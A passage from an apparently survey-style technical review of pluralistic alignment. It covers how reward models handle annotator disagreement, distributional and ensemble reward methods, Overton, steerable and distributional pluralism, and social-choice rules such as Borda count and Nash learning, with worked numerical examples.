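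Misreporting also requires knowing which responses compete most closely and roughly how others will vote, and most participants don't know this. An organized campaign could instead give people a simpler instruction, such as always ranking the other side's favorite last.

### Adjusting the gap between two scores

The simplest way to represent disagreement is to keep one score per response and shrink the gap between two responses' scores when people disagree. Soft labels do this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels produces smaller gaps than one trained on majority labels.

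Training a reward model on every annotator's label can narrow the gap between its scores for two responses without showing where people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. They found clear disagreement over the better response in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, often about length or format. Training on every label instead of the majority's made a model less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, its average confidence in the response it preferred fell from 79 to 67 percent. But the size of the gap predicted which pairs had divided people no better than guessing.

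Reward regularization changes the target for the gap. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, started with datasets that had one human judgment per pair and asked a language model, Llama 3, to judge each pair ten times. They calculated a margin

$$m = \frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_i - n/2\right|}{n/2}$$

where $j_i$ is 1 if judgment $i$ favors the second response and 0 if it favors the first, and $n$ is the number of judgments. A five-to-five split gives a margin of 0, eight to two gives 0.6, and a unanimous result gives 1. The training loss for a human choice of $y_w$ over $y_l$ becomes

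$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The model now has to score the winner higher by an extra $m$ to get the same loss. The scores within pairs that Llama judged unanimously therefore end up further apart, while evenly split pairs are trained as before.

To test this, three annotators guessed how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs. The correlation between the model's predictions and these guesses rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The guesses may not match how a population would vote, and the results varied between datasets, with a large gain on 25 PRISM examples and a small loss on 25 from another source.

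The formula's margin also ignores which response Llama preferred. If the human chose one response and Llama chose the other all ten times, the margin is still 1. Training then pushes the scores further apart in the human's favor, as if the two had agreed.

### Giving each response a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, gives each response a range of scores. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

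$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Another version divides the probability among ten fixed scores.

The first version can fit the invented case almost perfectly if A has a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 1, while B and C have means of 0 and −0.01 and standard deviations of 0.002. It then predicts that 55 percent prefer A to B, 55 percent prefer A to C, and nearly 100 percent prefer B to C. The model correctly represents A as divisive and the others as uncontroversial, but the developer still has to choose a winner. A has the highest mean, but a cautious developer who compares 1st percentiles would choose B, because A's is about −2.2 and B's is close to 0.

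Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the first version of the method, this share was 89 percent for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone. It fell to 53 percent when they combined the two, which showed that the method could detect the mixture without any information about it.

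They also tested 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, where a user had tricked a chatbot into writing the harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 25 percent of the time. The ten-score version did so 32 percent of the time when they compared mean scores, but 13 percent when they compared the bottom 1 percent of scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent either way.

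Penalizing replies with a wide range of scores worked because, in this dataset, a wide range often meant that a reply was helpful but harmful. A reply about same-sex marriage might have an equally wide range because people hold opposing views, and the rule would penalize it too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on disagreement between real annotators. In the table, accuracy is how often a model's choice of the better response matched an individual annotator's. Detection is the chance that the model rated a randomly chosen pair that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than one they agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5.

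| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Original mean and spread | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of each rating | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

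The original method detected some disagreement but was barely better than chance at choosing the preferred response on MultiPref. The revised version also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant, and it accounted for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. These changes restored its accuracy at choosing the preferred response. Even the best score for detecting disagreement is modest, so a developer who used the method to find divisive responses would make many mistakes.

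Disagreement is hard to represent partly because a pairwise share can't distinguish a small gap in means with a small spread from a large gap with a large spread. A 60–40 split fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Fang and colleagues solve this by also asking whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84 percent of judgments put a response above the low bar and 50 percent put it above the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69 and 50 percent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

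In one comparison of models trained on MultiPref, using the answers as extra labels raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73.2 to 80.4 percent. On a second benchmark, it rose only from 57.7 to 58.2 percent, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels reached 59.3 percent. The extra labels came from AI judges and other reward models, not from people, so some of the gain may come from the judges' knowledge of quality, and the resulting spread may not reflect how much people differ. A public consultation could ask participants both questions directly.

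Even an accurate spread of ratings doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose half of the participants love response X and half hate it, and the same is true of Y. If the same people love both, a reply that offers X and Y will still please only half of the participants. If those who hate X love Y, everyone will find something they love. In both cases, X and Y have the same mean rating and spread, and neither is preferred to the other overall.

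### Using several reward functions

An ensemble can keep such patterns, because each of its reward functions ranks all the responses. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each function $r_j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the functions vote:

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

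The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when function $j$ prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, $\hat p$ equals the share of people who prefer $y_1$. It is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the two is at most $\varepsilon$. In the invented case, two functions are enough. One has weight 0.55 and ranks A over B over C, and the other has weight 0.45 and ranks B over C over A.

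Larger populations don't need larger ensembles. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of functions required grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Drawing $k$ people at random and giving their reward functions equal weight is enough. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one response, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. However, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP), even for one prompt with known shares.

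The researchers therefore build the ensemble one function at a time. They train the first on the observed shares, calculate the remaining errors, train the next to correct them, and then readjust all the weights. They tested this on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with model-generated scores. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error than the best possible single function that always votes for one side, and the gains tapered off after about six functions.

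This baseline was easy to beat because a function that always votes for one side predicts a share of 0 or 100 percent, so its squared error on a 60–40 split is at least 0.16. A single Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 60 percent and avoid that error. It would be a more informative baseline on sets of responses like the invented case, where one score per response can't fit the shares.

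The members of a calibrated ensemble also may not correspond to real groups. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every pair splits 50–50. The pairs split the same way if half rank A over C over B and half rank B over C over A. Everyone ranks B second in the first population, so B is the compromise, but in the second the compromise is C and half the people rank B last. An ensemble trained on the pairwise shares could learn either pattern.

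Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to match the shares. They found that the functions in their ensembles ranked responses differently from each other. But each function after the first learns to correct earlier errors, so it may not represent any person's point of view.

Richer data would help because identifying hidden types of annotators requires rankings of at least three responses, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). OpenAI and the PRISM-X team both collected rankings of four, but a developer who splits these into anonymous pairs discards the information that would distinguish the two populations.

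An ensemble might also include a function that represents extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with people unusually often while limiting the loss of calibration. The guarantee is loose when people are divided. In the dataset where annotators agreed most, 84 percent sided with the majority on average, so even the best function would disagree with a random annotator 16 percent of the time. At one setting of the theorem, a function for that dataset counts as an outlier only if its disagreement rate exceeds 48 percent plus an allowance for calibration error. Such outliers could hold up to half the ensemble's weight. Removing them may also remove the sincere views of a small group that differs from everyone else.

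### Do reward models predict what minorities prefer?

A model can closely match a population's overall approval rate and still make large errors about a small group. If a tenth of the population rejects a response that everyone else likes, a model that predicts unanimous approval is off by only 10 percentage points.

Muhumuza and colleagues tested their hate speech classifiers against minority votes as well as majority ones. Classifiers that used majority labels, soft labels or separate predictions for each annotator all scored about 0.3 for agreement with the minority. The test itself partly explains these scores, because a classifier that gives each post one label can't match both sides. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that reward models for chatbots may have the same problem, but present this as a hypothesis to test.

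For chatbot responses, the answer depends on how the minority is defined. *PAFO* (2026) measures how often other users share each user's preferences and counts the 15 percent with the least support as the minority. This can find people with unusual views whom demographic labels would miss, but the users are simulated. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* uses real people from PRISM and defines minorities by country. It removes the pairs on which a country's participants agree with a general reward model, because those pairs would make any model look good at predicting that country's preferences.

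*RMGAP* (2026) takes a third approach. It states the user's preference in the prompt and checks whether the reward model scores the matching response highest. It covers 24 model configurations. A model could pass by following the stated preference even if it has learned nothing about which preferences are common or what users want when they don't say.

Reward models may also favor the same groups' opinions regardless of who trains them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared how models scored answers to opinion questions with how different groups had answered them. How closely a model matched people's opinions depended mainly on the model, but models tended to match the same groups more closely than others. If that pattern holds for chatbot replies, combining existing reward models would repeat the bias, and a wider range of views would have to come from the people who supply the preferences.

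A developer could test this more directly with the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged. They would train a model on some of the prompts, then measure its accuracy on the others separately for annotators who usually side with the majority and those who usually don't. Learning each person's weights on shared reward functions has so far added almost nothing on this dataset, so accuracy might well be poor for the second group.

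## What should a model say when the public is split?

A developer who could predict exactly how people divide over a question would still have to decide what the model should say. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible aims. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a particular perspective on request. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

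Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three aims with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. In their hypothetical figures, 50 percent of people want many more, 30 percent want more but with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep the present rules. The same votes lead to different replies and different training data:

| Aim | What users see | Training data built from the votes |
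|---|---|---|
| Overton | Everyone gets a reply that explains all three positions | Pairs in which a reply with all three positions beats one that omits a position |
| Steerable | Someone who asks for the case for exemptions gets that case | Separate pairs for each position, with the position stated in the prompt |
| Distributional | Half of users get a reply in favor of many more streets, 30 percent get one in favor of exemptions, and 20 percent get one in favor of the present rules | A soft label of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |

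Only the distributional model needs the exact shares. An Overton model uses the shares only to decide which positions to include, and a steerable model should serve the 20 percent and the 50 percent equally well.

### Presenting the range of views

Wu and Bodhwani use two measures for Overton pluralism. Coverage is the share of people's positions that appear in the reply, and validity is the share of positions in the reply that people actually hold. Suppose a reply explains the two most popular positions and adds a total ban on cars, which nobody in the survey wanted. Its coverage and validity are both 2/3. Without validity, a model could get a perfect score by listing every imaginable position.

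*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Each participant answered three questions in their own words and voted on at least ten other people's answers to each. They also rated how well replies from eight models represented their view, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted people into opinion groups by their votes, much as Polis does, and counted a group's view as covered if the group's average rating was at least 4.

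On average, the models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, covered 39 percent of the views. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight replies satisfied its holders raised the figure to only 69 percent. A second version of the score gives larger groups more weight. In the car-free streets example, a reply that satisfied only the two largest groups would score 0.67 on the first version and 0.8 on the second. The models averaged 0.48 on the second version, less than the 0.52 they would have scored by satisfying only the largest group on every question.

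Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, but the small groups are probably a bigger problem. Each question had about 60 participants, so a view held by 5 percent of them, like one of the six on gun control, was represented by about three people. An average of three ratings can easily reach 4 by chance, while an average of 40 ratings rarely will.

The developer also has to decide how much support a view needs to be included. A cutoff of 25 percent would leave out the people who want to keep the present rules. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests using justified representation, the condition that Halpern and colleagues applied to lists of statements. A group then needs $1/k$ of the population to be guaranteed one of the $k$ places in the reply. If the reply has room for five positions, all three groups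 in the example are guaranteed a place. With room for four, the smallest group loses that guarantee, and with room for three, only the largest group has it.

This rule includes positions that enough people hold, so it can leave out a strong argument that has few supporters. Sorensen and colleagues would count an answer as reasonable if it has either some evidence or substantial public support, and they allow developers to add restrictions for safety. They also suggest that a reply state how much support each position has, since readers might infer from three paragraphs of equal length that the positions are equally popular.

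### Answering from a requested perspective

A steerable model should follow the requested perspective faithfully, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that a large change in its answers doesn't show that it has. When the perspective is that of a real group, they measure

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

where $P_H^g$ is how group $g$ actually answers, $P_0$ is how the model answers by default, and $P_g$ is how it answers when asked to represent the group. $D$ is a distance between two sets of shares. One option is the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the shares and divides by 2, so that 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

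Suppose people with limited mobility split 20–60–20 over the three positions, while the model splits 50–30–20 by default, a distance of 0.3. Asked to answer as people with limited mobility would, the model shifts to 10–80–10. Its answers have moved by 0.5 but are still 0.2 away from the group's, an improvement of only 0.1, because the model stereotypes the group by giving the most common view 80% instead of 60%.

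A user might also want to control how strongly a reply expresses a value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models and found that they responded unevenly to requests for different strengths. Strength is also hard to measure. When several language models scored the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed 48 percent of the time about whether a text supported or opposed a value. Scoring the texts by ranking them against each other reduced this to 29 percent.

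The developer has to set limits on steering. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of a perspective a developer might not allow, but deciding which others to exclude is as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable. The developer must also decide what counts as a request for steering. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer perspectives once a user had revealed a belief. Someone who mentions that they cycle to work may get a one-sided reply about car-free streets without having asked for one.

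### Answering in proportion

Under distributional pluralism, a user who asks once sees one position and may not learn that there are others. Sorensen and colleagues see it as most useful for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey, and as unsuitable where a company needs tight control over a chatbot, as in customer support. (Whether choosing at random is a fair way to settle a disagreement is a separate question.)

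Total variation distance can measure success here too, but it doesn't show which opinions are missing. A model that splits its answers 50–50–0 over the three positions and one that splits them 70–20–10 are both 0.2 away from the public's 50–30–20 split. The first model, however, never gives the answer that a fifth of the public supports. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately whether a model still gives the less common answers.

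The developer also has to choose the population. For car-free streets, it might be the city's residents, only those who live on the affected streets, or everyone who uses the chatbot. Overall figures can hide errors about groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's two equally large groups, 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. If a model swaps the two groups' preferences, its distance from the public is 0 overall but 0.6 within each group.

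Few researchers have checked all of these possibilities. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found 29 that specified both an aim and a real population to compare the model with. Some of the 29 appear more than once in this table:

| Aim | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

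None of the Overton studies compared how well replies cover the range of views in different countries or subgroups. (The review counts Poole-Dayan and colleagues' American sample as a whole population because it uses the middle column only for studies that treat geography as a condition or comparison.) A developer who wanted to represent disagreements among, say, members of one religion would find no ready-made test in these studies. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the counts depend on their criteria, especially the zero for steerable pluralism, because studies of steering often don't name a population.

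### Training a model to match the public

Modular Pluralism (2024), an early attempt to build such models, combined a general language model with others that represented particular communities. To match a population's proportions, it weighted each community's model by the community's size. To present a range of views, it used another model to summarize the communities' answers, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. That paper instead trains a single small model to present several views.

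In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) objects that this works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Wu and Bodhwani point out that with equal weights, dividing one perspective into two would increase its influence. If the developer counted "more car-free streets downtown" and "more car-free streets everywhere" as separate positions, supporters of broad expansion would get half the weight instead of a third.

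Jo trained a small version of Meta's Llama, with one billion parameters, to match its answer probabilities to the share of survey respondents who chose each answer. The main dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Jo used 70 percent of the questions for training, 15 percent to choose the best version of the model, and 15 percent for testing.

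Jo measured the error by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the public's answers. Training reduced the average error from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. Jo also tried adjusting only how spread out the model's answers were, without training it. One adjustment for all questions reduced the error to 0.17, and a separate adjustment for each question, which requires knowing the real survey result, reduced it to 0.11.

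In a further experiment with more Pew data, Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. The error fell in all but one case. The largest improvements were on related topics, such as trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely topics are related. But some of the transfer may come from the model learning to spread its answers more realistically, which training on any topic might teach. A single adjustment to the spread of the answers had provided more than half of the original improvement.

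The training also made the model do worse on a general knowledge test, perhaps because that test also used lettered options. A second model, which Jo trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on the same test but left about one in three stories unfinished and told jokes without punch lines. These problems may have come more from the format of the data, which taught the model to answer in a few words, than from the attempt to match the proportions of people's answers.

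Jo also asked the models open-ended questions, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare. Training on OpinionQA made no noticeable difference to these answers, even though the model had learned to choose lettered options in roughly the public's proportions. This may be the most important result for a chatbot developer. The experiment used one very small model and only eight open-ended prompts, so a larger model might behave differently.

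A model may also be able to describe how the public divides without answering in those proportions. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that the percentages a model states when asked about public opinion are closer to survey results than the probabilities it assigns to its own answers. Those probabilities tend to favor one or two options too heavily. A developer who wants users to know about a split could have the model state the percentages, so that different users don't get different answers.

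Ordinary training seems to make models worse at matching proportions. On multiple-choice questions from international surveys, Sorensen and colleagues found that almost all the models they tested were closer to people's answers before alignment training than after. For one version of Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. But *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that aligned models' open-ended answers seem less varied largely because each one is longer and combines views that the original model gave in separate answers. These findings are compatible because a model can't combine views when it has to pick one option.

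### Opinions about an issue and preferences about an answer

Training on any of this data means assuming that a person's opinion on an issue shows how they want a chatbot to answer. Someone who firmly supports car-free streets may still want to hear the case against them. Some PRISM participants asked for all sides so they could decide for themselves, and CoVal's criteria include a neutral tone. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution that PRISM's short written answers reflect whatever was on people's minds at the time.

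Stray and colleagues tested the difference directly. They recruited 7,434 Americans and asked each for their position on four of 20 contested issues, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, the participant then rated one AI reply to a question based on a real Reddit post. Some replies argued for one side, and others gave a short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The table shows average approval, from 0 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval:

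| Reply | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Presents both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People gave the highest approval to replies that took their side. Approval was only about 0.06 lower when the reply presented both sides, compared with about 0.27 lower when it argued for the other side. Fairness ratings fell by at most 2 points out of 100.

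We can use these figures to compare the three aims if we accept averaging different people's approval. If the public is evenly divided, a model that took each side half the time would average 0.61 approval, while one that always presented both sides would average 0.69. A model that always took the same side would do better than one that always presented both sides only if more than about 78 percent of people were on that side. A model steered to each user's own side would score highest, at about 0.75, but it would rarely show people the other side's case.

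Some participants objected strongly to balanced replies, though the averages don't show it. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 0.26 lower for the balanced reply than for the one that took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, the gap for liberals was 0.14. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Still, only 4 percent of ratings for balanced replies were very low, compared with 14 percent for one-sided ones.

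The study is limited evidence of what people want from their own chatbots. Participants saw one reply per issue, so they never chose between a balanced reply and a one-sided one. They also rated answers to someone else's question, and the results compare people by which side they took, not by how firmly they held their views. Even so, a developer couldn't have predicted these ratings from the votes on the issues alone, because people couldn't vote for presenting both sides. A consultation could collect this information by asking participants which kinds of reply they would accept, as well as what they think about the issue.

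Approval also differs from coverage. Adding a view to a reply can never lower its coverage, but Stray and colleagues point out that it can lower approval among people who object to that view or dislike long answers. They therefore propose a different target. Their method first rules out any reply if another gets higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. It then chooses the remaining reply with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The balanced reply met this standard on 60 percent of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15 percent.

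### Questions with a correct answer

On a factual question, a model that reproduced public opinion would also reproduce the public's mistakes. Suppose 20 percent of people wrongly believe that antibiotics cure colds. A distributional model would give this answer to one user in five. A steerable model might defend it on request, and an Overton model with a cutoff of 20 percent or less would present it as a reasonable view.

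Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones, and use Overton pluralism only for questions without an established correct answer. But they count an answer as correct if people can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority from various backgrounds would accept it. By the second standard, a mistake that nearly everyone makes would count as correct. For factual questions, a developer would have to rely on evidence and ignore the votes.

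Many questions are partly factual. Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend mainly on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect requiring approval from both sides to encourage accuracy, because people would object to misleading arguments from their opponents. They haven't tested this, and the requirement wouldn't help with a mistake that both sides share.

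A developer can often separate the factual part of a disputed question from the part that depends on values. Whether closing a street to cars moves traffic to the next street is a factual question, so a reply can give the evidence. How much inconvenience to drivers is acceptable depends on values, so the reply can present the range of views. It can also mention that many people are wrong about the facts, as long as it doesn't present their belief as true.

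## Why must a single deployed model still settle the disagreement?

A reward model can return a separate score for every participant, but a user who types a prompt usually gets one reply. The policy that generates the reply has one set of probabilities for that prompt, so some rule has to turn the many scores into one choice, even if that choice is to refuse to answer or to pick a reply at random.

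Keeping people's preferences separate, as Zhong and colleagues do, makes this choice visible, but the developer still has to make it. In the invented case of the hundred participants, an ensemble of two reward functions reproduces all the votes. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such an ensemble for Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism, but the developer can't tell from the votes which of these to choose.

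### Four rules and two winners

In that case, 55 participants rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. Four reasonable rules give three different results:

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison | A | It beats both B and C by 55 to 45 |
| Borda count | B | It gets 145 points, compared with 110 for A and 45 for C |
| Worst-off participant, by rank | B | Nobody ranks it below second, while 45 people rank A last |
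| Favorite of a randomly drawn participant | A 55%, B 45% | 55 people rank A first and 45 rank B first |

Majority comparison always gives the larger group its favorite. The Borda count and the worst-off rule favor the response that everyone finds acceptable. The random draw gives each group influence in proportion to its size, which is also the aim of *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). But the draw would never pick a compromise that nobody ranks first.

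The rules also need different data. Majority comparison and the Borda count need only pairwise tallies, while the worst-off rule requires a record of which votes came from the same person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, but two per person can be enough under some conditions.

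Whoever writes the list of responses can also influence the result. Suppose the developer adds a clumsy paraphrase of A, which everyone ranks just below the original. A's Borda count rises to 210 and B's only to 190, so A now wins. This is a practical problem because language models tend to write many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble others on the list, but then the developer has to define resemblance.

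Near-copies of an answer can also hurt it by splitting its votes. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine a group in which 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and only first choices count, the Indian restaurant can win with 48 percent.

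### What ordinary training does with the scores

Most developers don't pick a rule from this list. They fit one reward to everyone's votes, then train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. The best possible policy for that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving it, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fitted rewards in the invented case were about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The result depends on both the penalty and the starting model:

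| Starting probabilities (A, B, C) | Penalty $\beta$ | Trained probabilities (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | 33%, 55%, 12% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.1 | Under 1%, over 99%, near 0% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1 | 79%, 17%, 4% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.1 | 4%, 96%, near 0% |

The mixture in the top row doesn't match anything the participants said. It gives C 12 percent although everyone prefers B to C, and it gives A only a third although 55 people rank it first. With a weak penalty, nearly every user gets B. Developers usually set the penalty to keep the policy from producing odd text, but their choice also determines how much of the disagreement remains in the model's responses.

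### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single reward with a game between two policies. Each policy's score is the share of people who prefer its response to the other's. Training aims for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Developers approximate it through self-play, training a model against versions of itself.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. In the invented case, that response is A, with or without C on the list, so the 45 participants who rank A last would get it every time.

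When majority preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture. Mishra (2023) gives such a set of preferences in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, and it would arise here if 25 of A's supporters moved C to the top of their ranking. Thirty participants would then rank A over B over C, 45 would rank B over C over A, and 25 would rank C over A over B. A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The equilibrium gives A 50 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C 10 percent. Against this mixture, each of the three responses wins half the time.

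In practice, Nash learning also includes a penalty for leaving the starting model, and the penalty can change the favorite. For the original hundred participants and a uniform start, a penalty of 1 gives A 35 percent, B 38 percent and C 27 percent. A penalty of 0.1 gives 55, 41 and 4 percent, and a penalty of 0.01 gives A about 99 percent of the time. (The same number means a stronger penalty here than in ordinary training, because win rates can differ by at most 1.)

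### How much average utility a method can lose

The votes alone don't show whether A or B would satisfy people more. Suppose the 55 get a utility of 1 from A, 0.9 from B and 0 from C, while the 45 get 1 from B, 0.5 from C and 0 from A. B's average utility is 0.945, compared with 0.55 for A. If the 55 valued B at only 0.05, its average would fall to 0.48 and A would be better, but everyone would vote as before.

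Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the ratio of achievable to achieved average utility, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that average utility is always at least half of what was achievable. The definition puts everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it assumes a comparison between people that can't be inferred from their choices.

They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities. A number $\eta$ describes how reliably people choose the response they like more. If each person makes only one comparison, then no method, even with unlimited participants, can guarantee a distortion below

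$$\kappa = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Nash learning achieves this limit. Without a penalty, standard training (RLHF or DPO) always picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most $\kappa^2$:

| $\eta$ | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
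| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because occasional mistakes reveal how close two responses are in quality. Someone who always picks the better response gives the same answer whether it is slightly or vastly better.

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a fifth of people get a utility of 1 from response X and nothing from Y, while everyone else gets 0.1 from Y and nothing from X. If $\eta$ is 5, each response wins almost exactly half the comparisons, although X's average utility is 0.20 and Y's is 0.08. If the list has many responses like Y and only one like X, every pair looks like a tie. A developer could then find X only by luck, and would usually get about 40 percent of the achievable average utility.

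Standard training can do far worse with a penalty. Suppose almost everyone gets a utility of 1 from response C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B, while two people in 10,000 get 1 from B and 0 from the others. The starting model hardly ever writes C, but nearly all the comparisons involve it. A and B both lose to C almost every time, but if $\eta$ is 10, B loses slightly less often because a few people prefer it, so B gets a higher reward than A. The penalty keeps the policy from moving to C, so training shifts it from A to B, whose average utility is 1/500 of A's. In constructions like this one, the distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$.

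Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this growth to the mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model writes. If the two match and the developer caps the rewards, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. They conclude that differences among users alone don't usually make RLHF break down. To apply this result, a developer can have people compare responses from the model that training will start from. That conflicts somewhat with showing people an unusually varied set of responses, which can reveal preferences that wouldn't show up in comparisons of the model's own responses.

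Despite these bounds, Nash learning is not the better choice for every population. In the case where B averaged 0.945, Nash learning would pick A and lose more than 40 percent of the achievable average, while the Borda count would pick B and lose nothing. A developer who cares more about the worst-off participant than the average would want a different measure.

### Which impossibility results apply

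Arrow's theorem applies to ordinary reward modeling because rewards put all responses in a consistent order. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual solution is to drop one of Arrow's conditions and let the ranking of two responses depend partly on other responses. In Bradley–Terry training, for example, adding response C to the list can move B above A.

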